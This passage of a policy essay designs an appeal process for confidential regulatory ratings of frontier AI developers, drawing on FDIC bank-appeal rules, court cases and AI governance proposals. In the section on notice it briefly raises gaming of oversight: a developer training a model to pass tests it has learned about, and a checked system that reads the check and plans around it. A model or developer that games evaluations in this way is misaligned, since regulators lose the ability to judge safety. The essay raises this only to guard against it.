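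Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Its test is demanding because a risk may be serious long before anyone can prove that it is imminent, and by then thousands of customers may be using the model. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, a court order cannot undo the release. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

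But developers have reason to resist a power to block first and explain later. The Pentagon acted on a false belief about Claude, and Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Competitors could also overtake a developer that had to hold back a model for the 200 days the expedited appeal took.

The California case suggests that a court can act quickly enough to make the first decision in some disputes, since Lin took only 17 days to issue a temporary order. But her evidence consisted of emails, letters and social media posts. A judge deciding whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon would have to weigh technical evidence, some of it classified, and would probably rely heavily on the government's experts.

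## What appeal rights a confidential rating of an AI developer would need

A hypothetical regulator examines frontier AI developers every year and gives each one confidential ratings for security, testing, incident handling and management. A developer rated "unsatisfactory" on management cannot release a more capable model until the regulator agrees.

Published proposals already contain some parts of a rating system for AI developers. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes supervisors who could read internal documents, interview staff, delay a model's release and, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. He models them on bank supervisors and accepts that they might use their discretion arbitrarily. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work. Americans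 for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes a fictional company called Unicorn that has to accept a permanent team of 10 to 12 federal examiners. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models, and rating a developer's management depends on that premise.

Several authors have suggested specific appeal rights for AI developers, mostly for licensing or testing models, but nobody seems to have published a full appeal process for a confidential rating. Anyone designing one would have to infer the rest, mainly from what has happened to banks.

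### Notice before the rating is final

Showing the developer a draft probably takes less effort than any other safeguard. For example, if examiners write that nobody at the company watches for intrusions at weekends, the company can send them the weekend rota, and they can delete the sentence.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) proposes giving developers a written explanation of the evidence, reasoning and standard behind any decision. Her proposal concerns the voluntary reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026, in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

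The FDIC's appeal guidelines do not give banks a right to see a draft. When the agency rewrote them, one commenter asked it to let banks respond to adverse findings before it issued them. Another wanted regular updates during the examination and a chance to correct factual errors. The FDIC replied that examination procedures were generally outside the scope of the appeal rules, but promised to consider the idea. A bank can usually tolerate this because the harm from a wrong rating builds up over months, but a developer may be two weeks from a launch.

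The Constitution may entitle an AI developer to a hearing before it loses a licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, infer this from *Bell v. Burson* (1971), which concerned a Georgia law that suspended an uninsured driver's licence after an accident unless the driver put up money to cover possible claims. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. Mark and Scher also note that courts let officials act before a hearing in an emergency, as when a city seizes rotten food.

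But a driver in Georgia already had a licence, while a developer waiting to release a new model may not yet have a legal entitlement to lose. Mark and Scher advise the government to issue licences that expire, to avoid creating a permanent one. Congress would do better to put the right to notice in the statute than to leave developers to claim it under the Constitution.

Giving notice also carries risks. A developer that knows a bad rating is coming could rush out its model, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) so that nobody can recall it. If the draft reveals how the examiners test models, the developer could train the next one to pass. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who should be able to stop frontier systems, warns of "a checked system that can read the check and plan around it". A short freeze on releases would deal with the risk of a rushed release. To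 protect its tests, the regulator could disclose its findings and reasons but withhold the test questions. Five working days should be enough to correct simple factual errors, and in a real emergency the regulator could act at once and hear the developer within days.

### Who should hear the appeal

The FDIC needs a permanent appeals office because it supervises thousands of banks. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts only three to six American companies at the frontier. If six developers appealed at the rate national banks did in 2024, roughly one appeal for every hundred banks, they would file about one appeal every 17 years. Developers would surely appeal more often than that, because they have more money at stake and more lawyers, but a permanent office would still have no appeals to hear most of the time.

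The FDIC faced a small version of this problem with resolution plans, which set out how to wind up a bank if it fails. It refused to let banks use the appeals process to contest decisions about these plans, partly because it makes few such decisions and might struggle to staff a panel with the right expertise.

Agency officials would be the easiest reviewers to find. They would already have security clearances, and they would remain answerable if a model they had allowed to be released did serious damage. But an official may not want to overrule a rating that the head of the agency, or the White House, is known to favour. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that officials with the power to approve models in advance would punish companies they disliked. De Mooy wants appeals to go to a different government authority, which would help against pressure from the regulator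 but not from the president.

Outside reviewers, by contrast, may be too close to the developers, since most people who understand frontier models well have worked for one, taken its research money or owned its shares. These conflicts are worse than at the FDIC, where a former banker from Tennessee has little to gain from the downgrade of a bank in Ohio. There are so few AI developers that holding back one company's model directly helps the others, so a reviewer who used to work for a rival may be as unsuitable as one who used to work for the company itself.

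Another proposal would have an industry body make the first decision. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) discusses this idea of a "FINRA for AI" and sees many problems with it. FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, overseen by a federal agency. The AI version would examine models before and after release, and developers would have to join and fund it. A developer could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The appeal would therefore be heard outside the organisation that made the decision, whereas a bank's appeal always stays inside it. But the developers funding the body would be competitors, and each would benefit directly when another was delayed.

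A list of perhaps a dozen part-time reviewers seems more practical than a permanent office. The FDIC opened its office with only three reviewers, but a longer list would let the regulator draw three names by lot for each case. One could be an engineer with no financial interest in any developer, one a former supervisor from a field such as aviation or nuclear power, and one a retired judge to run the proceedings. The LessWrong essay quotes Wills's list of remedies for supervisors growing too close to companies, which includes making them wait several years before working for a company. Reviewers could face the same wait both before and after they serve, although this would exclude many of the people with the most recent knowledge.

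### How much to defer to the examiners

Reviewers of a bank's rating can compare it with written definitions and manuals. A panel reviewing an AI developer's rating would have much less to compare it with. The LessWrong essay points out that there is no agreed way to measure a model's safety. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

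*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett and colleagues, recommended starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", because the field was so new. Starting this way may be sensible, but it gives an appeals panel hardly anything to apply. If the examiners think a risk is unacceptable and the company disagrees, the panel can only choose between two opinions.

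This could be a reason for the reviewers to defer to the examiners, who may have spent months inside the company, while the reviewers will have a few weeks with a file. If three part-time reviewers decided everything afresh, they would also be setting safety standards for the whole industry, one company at a time, and different panels might set different standards.

Yet without written standards, deference would leave the developer with almost no appeal, since an examiner could call nearly any management practice unsatisfactory.

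Splitting the rating into parts would help the panel decide how much to defer to the examiners. If they rated management unsatisfactory because executives had twice launched a model after the safety team asked for more time, the panel would have no reason to defer on whether that happened, which is a question of fact. It also should not defer on whether the examiners followed the regulator's own methods. It could give some weight to their forecast of whether the next model could help an amateur make a virus, provided that they wrote down their method beforehand and a second team got a similar result.

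The panel could also compare the executives' conduct with the company's own safety policy. If the policy requires the head of safety to approve every launch, and she did not approve these two, the examiners have a strong case without any theory of AI risk. But a company could make itself harder to criticise by writing a weaker policy, so the regulator would need some minimum requirements of its own.

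Mark and Scher calculate that a federal agency can need up to 208 days to get approval to send companies a new set of standard questions, and they want Congress to exempt AI regulators from the procedure. The exemption would let the regulator keep its standards current, but the regulator should hold a developer only to the version in force when the examination began.

### Who has to prove what

Authors who have considered the burden of proof have reached opposite answers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment may protect some of what developers make, in which case a licence to release a model could count as a restraint on speech. The law would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify a refusal. (These safeguards might not apply if a court decided that the licence had nothing to do with the content of speech.)

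*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that before starting a large training run, a company might have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do for their plants. Regulators might eventually have to approve some runs in advance.

The burden of proof may decide a dispute about a model before anyone has looked at the evidence, because the science is so unsettled that whoever bears the burden will often lose. In a dispute over a valuation, a bank and its examiners can argue until one of them turns out to be right. No amount of testing can prove that a model will never do something dangerous, so a developer asked to show that its model is safe cannot fully do so, even though it is the natural party to ask because it built the model and holds most of the evidence about it.

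A fairer rule would divide the burden according to what each side knows best. The regulator would have to prove the events it relies on, such as the two launches, and explain why they justify the rating. The developer would have to produce its own records and test results, and the panel could assume that anything the developer withheld would have hurt its case.

If the evidence is still evenly balanced, whether the rating stands could depend on its consequences. A rating that only brings more frequent inspections should be overturned, but one that keeps a company from publishing a model's weights should stand, because that release can't be undone. *Who Can Say No?* similarly calls for stricter rules for irreversible decisions.

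### A 270-day appeal against a 54-day release cycle

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* dates the preview of GPT-5.6 to 26 June 2026. The version number rose six steps in those 323 days, or one about every 54 days if each step was a release. GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 came only 29 days after GPT-5.1.

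An imaginary developer plans a release every 54 days, starting on 15 February 2027. On 1 February it learns that the regulator has rated its management unsatisfactory. It appeals under the FDIC's timetable, and everyone uses all the time allowed.

| Stage of the appeal | Latest date | Planned releases by then |
|---|---|---|
| Developer asks the examiners' director for a review | 2 April | 1 |
| Director decides | 17 May | 2 |
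| Developer appeals to the panel | 16 June | 3 |
| Panel meets | 14 September | 4 |
| Panel decides | 29 October | 5 |

If the rating blocks releases throughout the appeal, the developer misses five releases in a row. Even if it filed both its documents on the first possible day, the regulator could take until 31 July, by which time the developer would have missed four. The disputed model would probably be obsolete before the panel ruled, whereas a bank that wins after nine months still has the same branches and much the same loans.

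Governments have already shown that they can move faster. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of public use. De Mooy reports that the shutdown lasted 19 days. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and it got clearance for a broad launch after 12 days. Neither company had a published procedure for disputing the government's decision.

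### Release or restraint while the appeal is pending

The simplest way to protect the developer would be an automatic stay, which would suspend the rating as soon as the developer appealed. It could then release its model on 15 February as planned. The regulator would have a strong reason to decide quickly, and could not use delay as a punishment. Customers would benefit too. De Mooy notes that organisations such as universities, health systems and banks now depend on frontier models, and that they had no warning of the summer's shutdown.

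But if the rating was right, a badly managed company would have its new model on the market for 256 days before the panel upheld the rating. If the company had published the model's weights by then, the decision would come too late to matter. Any developer with a bad rating would appeal, however weak its case, because appealing would let it release its model.

A quick provisional review, with the safety limits in force until it ends, would avoid most of this. The developer would object by 4 February and the regulator would answer by 11 February. Three reviewers would then rule provisionally by 22 February on whether there was serious reason to doubt the rating and what harm a release might do. They could keep the limits, lift them or narrow them, for example by letting the developer sell the model only to vetted customers, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Three different reviewers would decide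 the full appeal by 2 May.

The two systems put the cost of a mistake on different people:

| | If the rating is wrong | If the rating is right |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stay | Developer releases on time and loses little | Public bears the risk from 15 February until the final decision, or for good if the weights are out |
| Provisional review, limits in force | Developer and its customers lose a week, or until 2 May if the first panel misses the mistake | Public stays protected unless the first panel wrongly lifts the limits |

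An invented example shows why speed matters. In it, a day's delay costs the developer and its customers $5 million, and one in ten contested ratings is wrong. The one-in-ten figure is close to the FDIC committee's record, since White & Case, a law firm, counted three full reversals in 29 appeals from 2009, but a developer's chances might be very different.

Out of ten appeals, then, one deserves to succeed. If the limits remain in force until 29 October, the developer with the wrong rating loses 256 days, or $1.28 billion. An automatic stay would prevent that loss but would also let the other nine developers release their models. The stay is worthwhile only if the expected harm from each of those nine releases is less than about $142 million.

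With a provisional ruling on 22 February, the wrongly rated developer loses seven days, or $35 million. The stay is then worth having only if the expected harm from each of the nine is below about $4 million. A release with a 1 percent chance of doing $1 billion of damage has an expected harm of $10 million, so letting it go ahead would make sense only under the slow system.

This assumes that the first panel never makes a mistake. If it missed half of the wrong ratings and the full decision came on 2 May, the threshold would rise from $4 million to about $23 million. If those developers had to wait until 29 October, the threshold would be $73 million, so the full appeal needs to be quick too.

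De Mooy would also set a maximum period for reviewing a model, after which the developer could release it unless the government invoked a defined legal power and gave its reasons. This would stop a regulator from blocking a release by doing nothing. But a small agency with two difficult cases at once might run out of time and allow the release of a dangerous model. A developer could also leave the agency too little time by sending important data on the last day, so late submissions should extend the deadline by a fixed number of days, and only once.

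Limits on internal use may matter more than a block on releases. The LessWrong essay argues that the most serious future risks may come from models that developers use internally for AI research before any release. A company barred from releasing a model could still use it this way while waiting for its appeal. If the examiners' complaint is that managers ignore their safety team, the limits should also cover internal use, perhaps by requiring the safety team's written consent for the riskiest experiments.

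### Evidence the developer cannot see

Some of the evidence against a developer might be secret. The examiners may have relied on classified research about biological weapons, a test that would be useless once companies knew the answers, or data from a competitor. Showing the developer everything could help it cheat, or help someone else build a weapon.

A company cannot answer evidence it has not seen. Officials also tend to overestimate how much they need to hide, as the Pentagon did with its memo on Anthropic. De Mooy would allow only narrow redactions for national security.

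British courts handle this problem in some immigration and terrorism cases by letting a lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, see the secret evidence and argue for the person who cannot see it. The advocate generally may not discuss the evidence with that person afterwards, which makes it hard to find out whether there is an innocent explanation. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people under strict terrorism controls must at least be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions.

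A panel for AI ratings could adopt both rules and add a technical expert, since a lawyer alone might not notice that a test was badly designed. Some of the company's engineers may have security clearances and could inspect classified results in a secure room. They should not see a competitor's data, but an independent expert could check it for them. The regulator should not be able to rely on evidence that it withholds even from the panel.

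### Publishing decisions about six companies

When the FDIC publishes an appeal decision without naming the community bank, readers usually cannot tell which of thousands of banks it concerns. Leaving out the name would not conceal a frontier developer. A decision about "a developer that postponed a model in February" would identify the company to anyone who follows the industry. With six companies, even a line in an annual report saying that one had an unsatisfactory rating would lead journalists to try to identify it, and they would probably succeed.

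Confidentiality is also less necessary for an AI developer than for a bank, because a developer has no depositors who might start a run. A poor rating might drive away customers and investors, but losing them would not make the developer's models more dangerous. Some information would still need protection, such as an unfixed security flaw. Employees might also speak less freely to examiners if they expected their words to be published.

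De Mooy wants prompt public notice, with the reason, when a review leads to a restriction. She also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what resulted. She would keep technical findings secret, but not the fact that a review took place. The Cato Institute goes further and wants public reasons that scientists and the industry can criticise. Few regulators willingly publish their own mistakes, but *Who Can Say No?* would have its proposed oversight body do so.

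If a rating delays a release, the regulator might as well name the company. It could publish the result and the legal reasoning immediately, and the technical details once they are no longer dangerous. Ratings that don't delay a release could stay confidential for a few years.

The developer should also be free to dispute its rating in public, as Anthropic disputed its designation. A company would quote the passages that favored it, so the regulator should then be able to publish a reply.

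### What a court could add

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to attach conditions, including disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A court is the only available reviewer whose members a president cannot replace, which matters if a developer claims that its rating was political.

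A vote in Congress would be slower and at least as political. It would also require hundreds of members to judge a rating that most of them could not see.

Litigation has limits too. A case that lasted years, as Builders Bank's did, would outlast many generations of models. A court that heard every technical dispute from the beginning would repeat the panel's work more slowly and with less expertise.

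A court could still decide whether the regulator had legal authority, followed its procedure, had evidence for its main factual findings and treated similar companies alike. The law should treat a rating as final, and so open to challenge in court, as soon as it delays a release, because banks have struggled to show that they can sue over a rating alone. It should also let a developer go to court if a provisional restriction lasts more than, say, 30 days. A judge who found a serious error would normally send the rating back to the regulator with a deadline, and could lift the restrictions in the meantime if the regulator had no real case.

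### When the rating is too lenient

Under the bank rules, only the rated company may appeal, so nobody would contest a rating that was too generous. If an AI developer were rated too generously, the harm could fall on a hospital that hackers attack using the developer's model, or on people who have never heard of the company.

An appeal system that only the rated company can use gradually makes ratings more generous. Suppose that examiners get ten ratings wrong over several years, five too harsh and five too lenient. The developers appeal the harsh ones, and the panel corrects four. That leaves one harsh mistake and five lenient ones. Examiners who dislike being overruled also have a reason to rate leniently, because developers appeal only the harsh ratings.

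Other pressures could also make ratings too lenient. According to the LessWrong essay, excessive leniency is the main danger when supervisors work closely and secretly with companies, though supervisors could also become too demanding. *Check Before Launch*, in which the centrist think tank Third Way argues for compulsory reviews, warns that political interference could let more dangerous models onto the market. A president who could influence ratings could use them to reward some developers as well as to punish others.

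If anyone could appeal, competitors would use appeals to delay each other's launches, and campaigners who oppose AI altogether might contest every good rating. Both groups would also need to see confidential material to argue their case properly. These are strong reasons to limit who can start an appeal, but they do not justify barring everyone from doing so.

The regulator could employ a public advocate, separate from its examiners, with access to every rating and the right to challenge one as too lenient. Employees of the developer, outside researchers and even competitors could send the advocate evidence without seeing the rating. The advocate would decide whether to appeal and would have to give whoever sent the evidence a written answer, with any secrets removed. An examiner whose superiors had raised a rating over her objections could also take the case to the advocate. The advocate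 would need a fixed term and protection from dismissal, because the work would often antagonize colleagues.

Suppose the examiners had instead rated our developer's management satisfactory on 1 February. Two days later, a member of the safety team sends the advocate emails showing that executives had overruled the team twice and hidden this from the examiners. The advocate asks the provisional panel to hold back the release due on 15 February. The company gets the same chance to reply that the regulator would have had, and the panel rules by 22 February. The challenge would not delay the launch unless the advocate persuaded the panel's chair before 15 February that a week's pause was justified, so a weak complaint would only take up some of the company's lawyers' time.

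A bank regulator could recheck only a sample of its ratings. With only six AI developers, a second team could recheck every rating each year, or compare how all six developers handle the same problem, such as objections from their own safety staff. That would catch some lenient ratings that no employee had reported.
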